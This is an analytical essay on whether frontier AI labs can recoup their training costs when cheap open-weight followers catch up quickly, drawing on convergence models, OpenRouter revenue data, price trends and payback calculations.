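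### The case that leads must shrink

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, makes a theoretical argument that money will eventually buy very little advantage (summarised in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI*, 2026). A "meek" model is one with a small budget. In the paper's simulation, a leader and a meek developer each start by spending $1,000 on a training run. The leader then multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year, while the meek developer keeps spending $1,000.

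*Each extra dollar buys less.* The researchers measure a model by its loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to the right answer. Loss falls as compute grows, but more and more slowly. A simplified form of the relationship is

loss = E + k × C^(−b)

where C is the effective compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and k and b are constants. If b is 0.15, which is close to published estimates, a developer needs about a hundred times as much compute to halve the avoidable part of the loss.

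*Small budgets buy more each year.* The brief assumes that chips double in computing power about every two years and that better algorithms double effective compute about every eight months. At those rates, $1,000 buys the meek developer roughly four times as much effective compute each year. The leader gets the same improvement on top of its growing budget.

*The gap widens, then narrows.* After t years, the difference in loss is proportional to

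4^(−bt) × (1 − 3.6^(−bt))

The part in brackets comes from the leader's extra spending and rises towards one but can never exceed it. The other part keeps falling as both developers benefit from shared progress. With b at 0.15, the gap is widest after about three and a half years. After ten years, the leader is spending around 365,000 times as much as the meek developer, yet the gap is less than half its peak, because it can never be larger than the meek model's avoidable error, which shared progress keeps reducing.

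The researchers expect a similar pattern for the compute a model uses while answering, since each further improvement there also takes exponentially more.

This argument predicts that the leader's advantage in quality will shrink, even as its lead in time grows. In the worked example, the meek model after ten years is as good as the one the leader had 4.8 years earlier, and that delay keeps growing. The shrinking difference in quality would still hurt the leader, because customers won't pay much extra for a difference they can hardly notice.

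Whether they would notice depends on the argument's most important assumption, that loss is a good stand-in for economic value. Suppose one model gets 99% of the steps in a job right and another gets 99.9%. The two look almost identical on a single step. On a job with 500 steps, where any mistake makes the whole job fail, the weaker model succeeds less than 1% of the time and the stronger one about 61% of the time. As companies give AI longer jobs, small differences in error rate could become worth more even as they shrink.

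The simulation also assumes that both developers learn from the same kind of data and get better algorithms at the same time, although leaders now keep many of their methods secret. By the brief's own account, the model may not hold for AI trained on synthetic or specially chosen data, which could learn skills that humans lack, or in competitive settings, where a small edge can decide the outcome. The brief also describes the evidence that commercial models are converging as suggestive but sparse.

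### The case that leads can grow

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models how an early lead could become permanent. It compares two economies after the arrival of AI that can do any human job, and tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better AI encourages wider deployment, and deployment produces experience that improves the AI. Deployment also raises income, which pays for hardware that allows still more deployment. These effects can widen the gap, but it can also narrow as knowledge spreads to the follower and the leader's market gradually fills up.

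If hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the contest:

change in quality gap = λx × (quality gap) + β × (deployment gap)

change in deployment gap = ρ × (quality gap) + λz × (deployment gap)

A negative λ means a gap would shrink if left alone. β is how much deployment improves the AI, and ρ is how much improving the AI increases deployment. When both λs are negative, the leader pulls away only if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. For example, if each gap alone would shrink at a rate of 20% a year, λx × λz is 0.04, and the lead becomes self-reinforcing once β and ρ both exceed 0.2. Scarce hardware limits deployment, but a leader that reinvests enough of its income in hardware can still pull away.

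Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The two economies converged in only about 20% of them. The leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years in 39% to 62% of simulations, depending on the length of the initial head start and how fast capital adjusted.

These percentages depend heavily on which values Sytsma allowed. λx could be anything from −0.30 to 0.50, so in over 60% of the runs it was positive and a lead in quality reinforced itself from the start. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Only about 5% of the runs with a negative λx ended with a gap that large. Sytsma presents the results as possibilities rather than forecasts, and they don't settle the main question of whether better AI makes it easier for its owner to build better AI.

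The reinvestment loop also looks weaker for a company than for a country. A laboratory can buy hardware with income from deployment only if deployment is profitable, and a cheap rival reduces that profit. The learning loop may be more robust. Lambert argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. A developer that publishes its weights doesn't see how customers use copies running on other companies' servers.

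### AI research by AI

Some direct evidence now suggests that AI helps its owners build better AI. The independent evaluator METR examined internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

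OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Followers would struggle to match that usage, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, at least three times what a DeepSeek researcher earns.

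Followers benefit from AI research tools too. scaling01 notes that K3 was level with Fable 5 at writing efficient low-level code for AI chips. Such code makes experiments cheaper. If everyone speeds up equally, a given lead in capability lasts for fewer months, and leads grow only if leaders speed up more than followers.

If leads began to grow, the usual measure of the gap, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, would be slow to show it. Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader's rate of progress doubles, and the follower's rate stays the same. For the next four months, the follower is reaching levels that the leader reached before the change, so the measured gap stays at four months. But the follower will take ten months to match a model that the leader releases six months after the change. Leads could therefore have begun to grow even if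 measured gaps are steady in 2026.

Public comparisons also leave out models that laboratories keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, according to scaling01, but the public could not buy a model of about that level until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Measuring a gap from Fable 5's release could therefore understate it by up to three and a half months, although the February version may have been weaker. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

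An internal model earns nothing directly, so the gap between publicly released models is the better guide to how long a laboratory can charge high prices for a model. But a laboratory with a better model it hasn't released can respond to a rival's release by putting that model out.

### Whether followers can keep up

The estimates so far assume that followers will keep releasing cheap models close to the frontier. Lambert says the Chinese companies have done this with orders of magnitude less capital than their American rivals. He attributes this to lower pay, the lower cost of catching up, and having fewer customers to serve, which left more of their compute for training. This last advantage shrinks as they gain customers. Once K3 attracted more customers than Moonshot could serve, using chips for training meant giving up revenue.

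Compute is likely to become scarcer for Chinese laboratories. They have been renting American chips in other countries, which The Information described as crucial to K3's development. The Commerce Department's November rule requires an export licence for chips going to a foreign data centre if the centre provides Chinese firms with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). Lambert had joked to Moonshot's staff that a single OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand such chips.

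Citing insiders, Cornelißen also reports that Zhipu has moved the planned release of its next model, GLM-5.5, from November to the end of the year, and that the restrictions could push it into 2027. Without overseas computing, Moonshot could face a twelve-month wait, which would put the release of Kimi K4 in the middle of 2027. If no other open-weight model beat K3.1 Pro before then, the gap on Raschka's measure would reach about ten months. Distillation is also getting harder. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, cites a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic cut off its access.

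Followers may also stop publishing the weights of their best models. Lambert thinks most Chinese laboratories published weights for practical reasons, to win users and attention abroad, and otherwise have much the same goals as OpenAI and Anthropic. China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly backed open-source AI in the week of K3's launch, and days later Alibaba promised to publish the weights of its large Qwen 3.8 model. But in November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). A closed Chinese model can still undercut American prices, but its developer can serve only as many customers as its chips allow.

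American companies could take over some of the followers' role. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, 175 days after Fable 5 reached the same level by Raschka's count. That lag is almost three times K3.1 Pro's on release. But American export controls don't limit Amazon's supply of chips at home, and like Microsoft, it can profit from free models by renting out computing power.

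## What followers do to prices and sales

A laboratory loses money from a short lead only if customers move to the follower or pay less to stay. Laboratories rarely publish sales figures for individual models. The best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers reach models from dozens of developers through one API and can switch by changing one line of code. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses OpenRouter's records to estimate what each model earned between February 2024 and October 2026.

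### How fast a model loses its share

The researchers collected 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's rankings, filled in the latest weeks from its official data feed, and multiplied each model's weekly tokens by its list price. This gave them a weekly revenue history covering 358 model versions from 41 developers. A version is one fixed set of weights, so an update under the same family name counts as a new version.

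A version of an AI model answers a question as well in its second year as on its first day, so if its share of the market shrinks, customers have probably found something better or cheaper. The researchers call this fall in a version's earnings, relative to the market, its depreciation.

They defined frontier versions as those in the top tenth for capability at launch, and measured each version's decline from four weeks after launch because developers need time to adopt a new model. From then, the median frontier version lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue in twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks and about 96% in a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, reached 18% of revenue and was below 1% a year after its launch. Model developers typically announce a version's retirement after eleven months, when it has only 2.5% of its peak share left, and keep serving it until sixteen months.

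How quickly a frontier version loses share depends on the work. In programming, which accounts for half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, a version's share of tokens halves in nine weeks. In legal work it takes 22 weeks and in role-play 29, while in translation Zhang and colleagues found no decline over the first year. They suggest that the difference reflects how serious a failure is. A coding agent fails when its model fails, so its owner has a strong reason to upgrade, whereas someone who wants a trivia question answered can tolerate an older model.

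### Falling shares in a growing market

A model version can lose most of its market share without losing revenue. For example, a version with 12% of a market worth $10 million a month earns $1.2 million a month. If its share falls to 1% while the market grows to $120 million a month, it still earns $1.2 million.

Something close to this happened on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 28 frontier versions still on sale a year after release. Their median share of revenue had fallen by 91%, slightly less than the 96% figure because the weakest versions were no longer on sale. But total spending on the platform had grown about twelvefold, so the median version's revenue in dollars fell by only 8%. The fall was 39% when the frontier was defined by comparing each version only with others released in the same week.

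OpenRouter has grown faster than the laboratories have, so neither figure is a good guide to what a laboratory experiences. If OpenRouter had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78% in its first year. The laboratories make most of their sales elsewhere, so this range is probably closer to what they experience, provided that their other customers switch as quickly as OpenRouter's do.

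The argument about investment also depends on how much more a version would have earned without rivals, which nobody can observe. It might have kept its share and earned twelve times as much, but the market would have grown less, since better and cheaper models attracted much of the new use. Rivals therefore reduced the version's revenue by more than its fall in dollars suggests, but by less than its fall in share suggests.

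A company can also do well while sales of each of its model versions fall. Anthropic had the largest revenue of any developer in 106 of the 116 weeks up to May 2026, with between a third and two thirds of the total. It stayed ahead by releasing new versions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading developers, its lead in capability shrinks by roughly 40% to 50% a year. A version's sales fall much faster than this, because the developer reuses its methods and data in the next model.

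### Who takes the sales

When a leader loses sales to another leader's better model, the money still goes to a company that pays for frontier training runs, but when it loses them to a cheap follower, much of the money no longer goes to any such company. Ball's argument holds only if the losses to cheap followers are large.

Zhang and colleagues traced the losses using a standard model of how customers choose between products:

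share of version i = e^(aᵢ) / D

Here aᵢ is the version's appeal to customers, and D is the sum of e^a over everything on sale. A version can lose share because its own appeal drops or because D grows, which happens whenever a good new model arrives. To separate the two, the researchers took versions that were at least 26 weeks old and had not changed price, and assumed their appeal was constant. Any fall in that group's share then measures how much D has grown, and the researchers attributed the growth to the models that gained share.

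Newer versions from other developers accounted for 84% of the share lost in the first year, and the developer's own newer versions for 14%. Another 6% went to a residual category of free access and minor models. Price changes on older versions accounted for none of the loss. The figures add up to more than 100% because some versions won back a little share, partly by cutting their prices. The rivals' portion is between 76% and 90% for most reasonable choices of comparison group. If customers prefer to stay with the same developer when they upgrade, the developer's own newer versions take about a third, but rivals still take more.

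A developer's own releases can matter more than the average suggests, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had over 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its successor. Other companies released comparable models in the same weeks, so some of the lost share went to them.

The 84% puts a cheap model from DeepSeek and a better one from OpenAI in the same category, and the researchers do not divide it further. Their estimates of what customers value give some idea of the split. In their model, a version's appeal depends on capability and price as follows:

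a = θ × capability − λ × log(price) + other features

They estimate θ at 2.74, with capability measured in standard deviations across models, and λ at 0.69. A model one standard deviation better than an otherwise identical one gets about fifteen times as many tokens, while a model at half the price gets only about 1.6 times as many. These customers evidently cared a lot about quality, so a modest discount did little to make up for a weaker model.

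But cheap models have become a much greater threat as they have caught up, because they now need a smaller discount to attract as many tokens as the leader. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the best open-weight model went from 0.76 standard deviations behind the frontier to 0.39. On these estimates, it needed to be about 95% cheaper than the leader at the start of that period and about 79% cheaper at the end. The estimate of λ is probably too low, because expensive models may have advantages that the data do not capture. With λ at 1.87, the value that best fits how developers set their prices, the necessary discount falls from 67% to 43% over the same period.

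The researchers also calculate what would happen if developers stopped improving their models. A typical leader that stopped while its rivals continued would lose about 87% of its share a year. If every closed developer stopped at once, each would still lose about 41% a year to improving open-weight models. Measured as continuous rates of decline, the second is about a quarter of the first. That proportion is rough because the researchers use their residual category as a stand-in for open-weight models. They count paid models from DeepSeek and Moonshot as ordinary rivals, so the true proportion could be higher.

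These estimates mostly describe the market before open-weight models gained a great deal of ground in the second half of 2026. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) has more recent figures, covering the year to November, as does ifanr's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026), a Chinese technology press account of the same report.

| Share on OpenRouter | Earlier | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, of all tokens | 31% (December 2025) | 78% |
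| Open-weight models, of all spending | – | just over a quarter |
| Anthropic, of spending on coding | 76% (January 2026) | 39% |
| Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, of spending on coding | 4% (late 2025) | 34% |

Open-weight models account for most of the traffic, but closed models still account for nearly three quarters of the spending. These shares imply that the average closed-weight token costs about ten times as much as the average open-weight one. Some closed models are also cheap, so cheap models, open and closed, may account for more than a quarter of spending.

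In coding, the followers' gains were large enough to account for most of Anthropic's loss. Anthropic's share of spending fell by 37 percentage points between January and November, and the three Chinese companies gained about 30 over roughly the same period. Some of that gain may have come from companies other than Anthropic. But a year earlier the three had so little of the coding market that leaders must have been losing coding revenue mainly to one another, which was no longer true by late 2026.

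The leaders were also still taking a lot of share from each other, and cheap followers did not cause those swings. ifanr reports that among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, Anthropic had a 68% share at one point in June. OpenAI drew almost level in September with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic then recovered to 52% with Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Google's share rose from 19% to 34% in two weeks after it released Gemini 4 Neon.

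Spending on OpenRouter also grew 8.4 times between early January and late November. If closed models received nearly three quarters of that spending at the end of the period, their revenue there grew at least sixfold. If spending on coding grew at the same rate as the total, Anthropic's coding revenue more than quadrupled while its share halved. Cheap rivals took a good part of the growth, but they did not cause the leaders' sales to fall.

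### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter's data exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models that companies run on their own machines, and consumer apps. Large companies with negotiated contracts are also missing, and a bank that has spent months testing one model inside its systems will not replace it every twelve weeks.

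Zhang and colleagues accept that models probably lose value more slowly among such customers. They expect no such delay in developers' own consumer products, because a company usually makes its new model the default on the day of release. But this only moves sales from the company's old model to its new one. The missing parts of the market therefore suggest that leaders lose sales to rivals more slowly overall than on OpenRouter.

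Even these customers take time to switch. New frontier versions typically appear among an application's ten most-used models within a week, but the researchers estimate that half of the eventual shift in usage takes five and a half weeks. In a sample of 277 applications, they also found that the applications themselves were replacing old models with new ones, so the old models' losses did not come only from old applications falling out of use.

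Vercel's AI Gateway, a second marketplace, shows a similar but smaller shift towards open-weight models. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that these models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August, while the average price per token fell by 23.2%. Vercel's customers, like OpenRouter's, are software developers who can change models easily, so this confirms OpenRouter's trend among that kind of buyer but provides little evidence about large enterprises.

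### Prices in 2026

Developers rarely change the price of a model after releasing it. Zhang and colleagues found price changes in only 3.5% of weekly observations of paid versions, and increases were as common as cuts among the most heavily used versions. Yet the price of a given level of capability, adjusted for speed and other features, fell by 71% a year, because new models offered the same capability for less. Customers move to the new models, and the old ones lose buyers but stay at the same price.

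In summer 2026, though, two leaders did change their pricing. OpenAI announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5, according to *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026). None of these three models was its developer's best. Sonnet 5 cost $10 per million output tokens, more than twice as much as Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The pressure on prices was strongest where followers already had comparable models, as one would expect if customers still pay extra for the frontier.

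Liu's headline attributes the cuts to Chinese competition. Falling costs and American rivals may also have contributed. Tunguz (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had halved its cost of serving models. If that applied to Luna, its price could have fallen by about 50% without changing the gross margin, so an 80% cut would still have reduced the margin.

Some Chinese prices were rising when Liu's article appeared. In the week of 31 August, DeepSeek nearly quadrupled the price of V4 Flash, according to Zhang and colleagues, who describe the earlier price as promotional. That same week, DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Pro by a factor of 3.6, after cutting it by about 75% in June. A launch price that a follower cannot sustain still takes sales from a leader while it lasts, but it is a poor guide to long-term prices.

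Published discounts on open models vary widely, even within one month. Tunguz compared prices in July for a mix of nine input tokens to one output token. The median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was about 90% cheaper. In September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis' index, at 60% of the price. The open models closest to the frontier cost much more than the cheapest ones.

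The average price customers paid on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 per million tokens in January to $0.14 by November. Most of that 84% drop had causes other than a price war. According to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), OpenRouter attributes 33% of it to caching, in which a provider reuses earlier work on a repeated passage of text. It attributes another 28% to customers moving to open-weight models, 16% to a growing proportion of input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens, and only about 3% to lower launch prices for new models.

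Only some of this hurts a leader. Caching reduces the cost of serving a token as well as its price, so the gross margin can stay the same. The growth in input tokens comes mainly from AI agents, which reread their instructions and files at every step. Agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November, up from 19% a year earlier, and their tokens cost less than a third as much as those sent by human users. The 28% due to open-weight models bears most directly on Ball's argument.

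### The cost of a finished task

Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, thinks the alarm over K3 overlooked the cost of serving a model. A host that downloads someone else's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for the computing behind every answer.

Thompson also argues that customers are buying answers, so the price per token can mislead them. A barrel of oil from one seller is much like a barrel from another, but one model may need far more tokens than another to solve the same problem. The cost of a single attempt is

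cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

In July, K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30. As an invented example, suppose Sol reads 100,000 tokens and writes 20,000 to fix a software bug, while K3 reads 200,000 and writes 50,000 to fix the same one.

| Model | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
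| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.50 | $0.60 | $1.10 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.60 | $0.75 | $1.35 |

K3's tokens are 40% to 50% cheaper than Sol's, but the job costs 23% more with K3. Failures can widen the difference. If Sol succeeds in 90% of attempts and K3 in 80%, and the customer retries until the job is done, the average cost is $1.22 with Sol and $1.69 with K3.

The Decoder estimates that K3 and Sol cost about the same per task, which supports Thompson's view that heavy token use cancelled out K3's price advantage. This is much less likely to happen with the cheapest followers. In November, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash cost about $0.02 per million tokens on OpenRouter, counting all types of token, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.59, according to ifanr. DeepSeek's model would have to use about thirty times as many tokens to cost as much, so it is almost certainly cheaper for any task it can do reliably.

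Followers also can't charge less than their serving costs for long, but that alone does not protect a leader's margin. Suppose a company hosting an open-weight model spends $0.90 on a task and charges just over that. If the leader can do the same task for $0.40, it can match the price and have about $0.50 left to put towards its training run. If the leader also spends $0.90, matching the price leaves it almost nothing. Thompson concludes that the frontier laboratories will be fine, which requires their models to stay either better than followers' models or cheaper to run per task.

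Some followers were already charging little more than their serving costs. Zhang and colleagues compared the prices that developers of open-weight models charged with the lowest price from an outside host of the same weights, which they used as an estimate of serving cost. In data that end before K3's release, the implied gross margin was 19% for Moonshot and 10% for DeepSeek, compared with a median of 73% across all the developers' models. Neither company could cut prices much further without taking a loss, unless its serving costs fell.

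Hosts of the same model can charge very different prices. Fifty companies offered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, and the most expensive charged seventeen times as much as the cheapest. ifanr reports that customers also pay for speed, spare capacity and reliable use of tools. Many want hosts to promise not to keep their data, and accounts with that setting made up 22% of spending, up from 9% a year earlier.

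### Cheap models for routine work

Many customers use both kinds of model. Liu interviewed Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles who runs GLM-5.2 on a local server and finds it as good as Claude for about 70% of daily work. A video creator in Chengdu still considered Claude smarter at complex coding and went to some trouble to get around Anthropic's ban on users in China.

OpenRouter's figures fit this pattern. In October and November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 33% of the tokens that customers used for writing software. Claude Opus 5.5 handled only 3.5% but accounted for 27% of the spending. An agent may call a model more than a hundred times in one job, and its owner has little reason to pay Opus prices for every call. Liu reports that in August, Chinese models led in spending in only seven of nearly thirty task categories, even though eight of the ten most-used models were Chinese.

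With this division of work, leaders can lose more revenue to followers than the followers gain. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on a leader's model and moves 70% of that work to a follower that charges a thirtieth of the price for the same number of tokens. The leader loses $70,000 a month, while the follower gains only about $2,300. The follower receives less than a tenth of the customer's new total spending, although it has taken most of the leader's revenue from that customer. The leaders' losses could therefore be larger than the followers' quarter of spending on OpenRouter suggests.

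The leader recovers some of the lost revenue if the customer uses the savings to attempt harder work. Total spending on OpenRouter rose steeply in 2026, which suggests that many customers expanded their use. But OpenRouter found that weekly spending had not kept pace with token use since early October, and thought businesses might be managing AI costs more carefully.

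## Whether an expensive training run still pays

Ball's remarks about the narrow window after a model's release, which Willison excerpted in June 2026, were part of a complaint about the American government. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that month, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them. Ball argued that every week of delay left a laboratory with less time to recover a model's cost. Ball also pointed out that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to practically the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government.

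Neither remark mentions open-weight models, but a cheap competing model that arrives early does the same damage as an official delay, because both leave the laboratory with fewer months of good margins. The size of the loss depends on how much the laboratory's model has to earn in those months.

### The payback condition

Zhang and colleagues express the problem as a condition that a model version must meet to repay its development cost:

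gross margin × M × R ≥ C

C is the development cost. R is the version's annualised revenue four weeks after launch, which is what it would earn in a year if sales stayed at that level. Sales rarely do, since the median frontier version loses half its share of OpenRouter's revenue in twelve weeks. M, which allows for this, is the version's lifetime revenue divided by R, after discounting later revenue by 10% a year. If M is 0.53, a version with an R of $1 billion earns a discounted total of $530 million.

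M is larger when the market is growing. The table shows how much launch-rate revenue a $1 billion training run needs at two gross margins.

| Yearly growth of the market | M | Needed at a 60% margin | Needed at a 30% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | $4.2 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2.7 times | 0.53 | $3.1 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 4.5 times | 0.65 | $2.6 billion | $5.1 billion |
| About 12 times (OpenRouter) | 1.20 | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion |

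The middle rows are probably the most realistic, because OpenAI's total revenue was growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about four and a half times. But when the researchers divided each developer's reported revenue among its versions, the median version earned the equivalent of only 0.41 years of revenue at its launch rate, close to the no-growth row. OpenRouter's data leaves out large companies, which switch models more slowly, so including them would raise M.

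A requirement of $3.1 billion was daunting in mid-2025, when the largest developer's annualised revenue was about $10 billion, because one version would have had to bring in almost a third of that within a month of launch. It was less daunting a year later, when $3.1 billion was about 7% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put at $47 billion.

The condition can also be used to estimate roughly what the delays Ball complained about cost. If its rivals don't wait too, a laboratory that releases a version a month late loses about a month of sales at the launch rate. That is a twelfth of a year's revenue at that rate, or about a sixth of everything the version earns if M is 0.53.

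Recent estimates of gross margins mostly fall between the table's two columns. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's at about 44% for the second quarter of 2026, which may be too low. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's revenue that quarter was 2.08 times its spending on compute and infrastructure. Some of that spending went on other things, but even if all of it had gone on serving customers, the margin would have been about 52%. The ratio fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, which would imply a margin of 42% on the same assumption. Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, so by its own account, compute costs reduced its margin that quarter more than cheap rivals did.

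### Which costs a model has to cover

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have both suggested that individual models already pay for themselves. Dubach quotes Amodei's version, which treats each model as a separate company that makes a profit while its parent keeps founding new ones that cost far more. Suppose a model that cost $1 billion brings in $2 billion, and in the same year the laboratory spends $10 billion on the next one. The laboratory reports a loss of $8 billion even though its only finished model earned twice its cost. Dubach notes that this works only if each model keeps earning about twice its training cost. When a model costs ten times as much as the last, customers have to pay enough extra to maintain that ratio.

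Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested the claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model from August to December 2025. OpenAI does not publish accounts for each model, so they estimated its revenue and costs for all products over those four months. Revenue was about $6 billion, and the compute for answering users, including free users, cost about $4 billion. That left a gross profit of $2 billion, a margin of roughly 30%. After pay, marketing and office costs, OpenAI roughly broke even before research spending.

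OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. At $500 million a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn that back, but it had only four. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that counting four months of research is somewhat arbitrary, but they consider it conservative because GPT-5 also drew on earlier work.

They attribute GPT-5's short lead to competition, specifically from Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months. Google is not a cheap follower. The laboratories that spend heavily on training were already shortening the time each had to recover its costs, so cheap followers are responsible only for any further reduction.

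The verdict on Amodei's claim changes if a model has to repay only its final training run, not the experiments before it. Zhang and colleagues found estimates of the final run's cost for ten closed models. At a 60% margin, the median model earned 2.6 times that cost over its life, and at 30% it would have earned 1.3 times. Most of the cost estimates are unreliable, though, and the results ranged from 0.1 to 28 times. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research compute as on the final runs of the models they released. A typical final run therefore seems to have paid for itself, but the research programme around it did not.

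### What a laboratory keeps when a model ages

These figures would look very bad for investors if a laboratory had to start from nothing each time. Zhang and colleagues argue against judging the investment by a single version, because developers often release several versions from one base model and carry data, methods and software into the next generation. This spending continues to earn money after the first version has lost its customers.

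A model version loses about 96% of its value a year relative to the market, while a developer's lead in capability loses roughly 40% to 50%. At a 10% discount rate, a stream of profit that starts at $1 billion a year is worth about $300 million if it shrinks at the version's rate, and between $1.25 billion and $1.7 billion if it shrinks at the lead's rate. An investor who counted only the version would therefore miss most of the investment's value.

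How much this helps depends on how developers divide research spending between the two, which none of them discloses. Zhang and colleagues therefore worked out the 2025 accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic under different assumptions. From each company's revenue, they subtracted the cost of the compute used to serve customers and the value that its models and know-how lost during the year. The results below assume that know-how loses about 48% of its value a year, and all of them are shortfalls, even before subtracting pay and other costs.

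| Share of research compute that builds versions | OpenAI's shortfall | Anthropic's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $3.2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Half | $1.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| A tenth | $0.6 billion | $0.2 billion |

So if nearly all research spending creates lasting know-how, the reply accounts for most of the loss, but OpenAI still doesn't make a profit. It shows a surplus in every row if we leave out the $3.5 billion it spent serving non-paying users, which is reasonable if serving them is a form of advertising.

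The slower rate is uncertain, and the researchers' 90% interval for it runs from about 16% to 76% a year. It also depends on competition, because know-how loses value when rivals catch up. The researchers measured each developer's lead against the average of the five leading developers, so the figure doesn't show how fast a lead over cheap followers disappears. If followers are learning faster than they used to, know-how is also losing value faster.

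### The best size of a training run

Cheap rivals can reduce the profit from a training run without changing how large a run it makes sense to pay for. A simple model shows how. Suppose that a free rival exists and that customers will pay a laboratory only for the advantage its model has over the free one. The laboratory's profit is then

profit = N × T × (value of its model − value of the free model) − C

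N is the number of customers, T is the number of years the lead lasts, value is in dollars per customer per year, and C is the cost of the run. When the lead ends, a free model catches up completely and the laboratory earns nothing more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that serving a model costs nothing and that 100 million customers each value a model that cost C to train at $100 × log₁₀(C / $1 million) a year. A $10 million model is then worth $100 a year to each customer, and every tenfold increase in training cost adds $100, so a $1 billion model is worth $300.

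| Length of lead | Free rival | Best run | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | None | $4.3 billion | $36.4 billion | $32.0 billion |
| One year | Equal to a $1 billion run | $4.3 billion | $6.4 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Six months | Equal to a $1 billion run | $2.2 billion | $1.7 billion | −$0.5 billion |

The free rival removes nearly all the profit but doesn't change the most profitable size of the training run. It lowers what each customer will pay by $300 however much the laboratory spends, so an extra dollar of training adds as much revenue as it would without the rival. With a one-year lead, a laboratory that has spent C on training gains $4.3 billion / C in revenue from an extra dollar, so spending more raises profit until C reaches $4.3 billion, with or without the rival.

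A shorter lead does halve the size of the best training run, because each improvement earns money for half as long. Even the smaller run would lose about $0.5 billion, so the laboratory doesn't do it.

Investment therefore falls abruptly. As the lead shrinks from a year to seven and a half months, the best run shrinks in proportion, to $2.7 billion. At that point it only breaks even, and with any shorter lead the laboratory spends nothing. A better free model can also end investment suddenly. With a full year's lead, the laboratory would still choose a $4.3 billion run if the free model were as good as one from a $1.5 billion run, but would spend nothing if the free model matched a run of more than about $1.6 billion. An observer who saw spending hold steady as free models improved could not tell how close the laboratory was to spending nothing.

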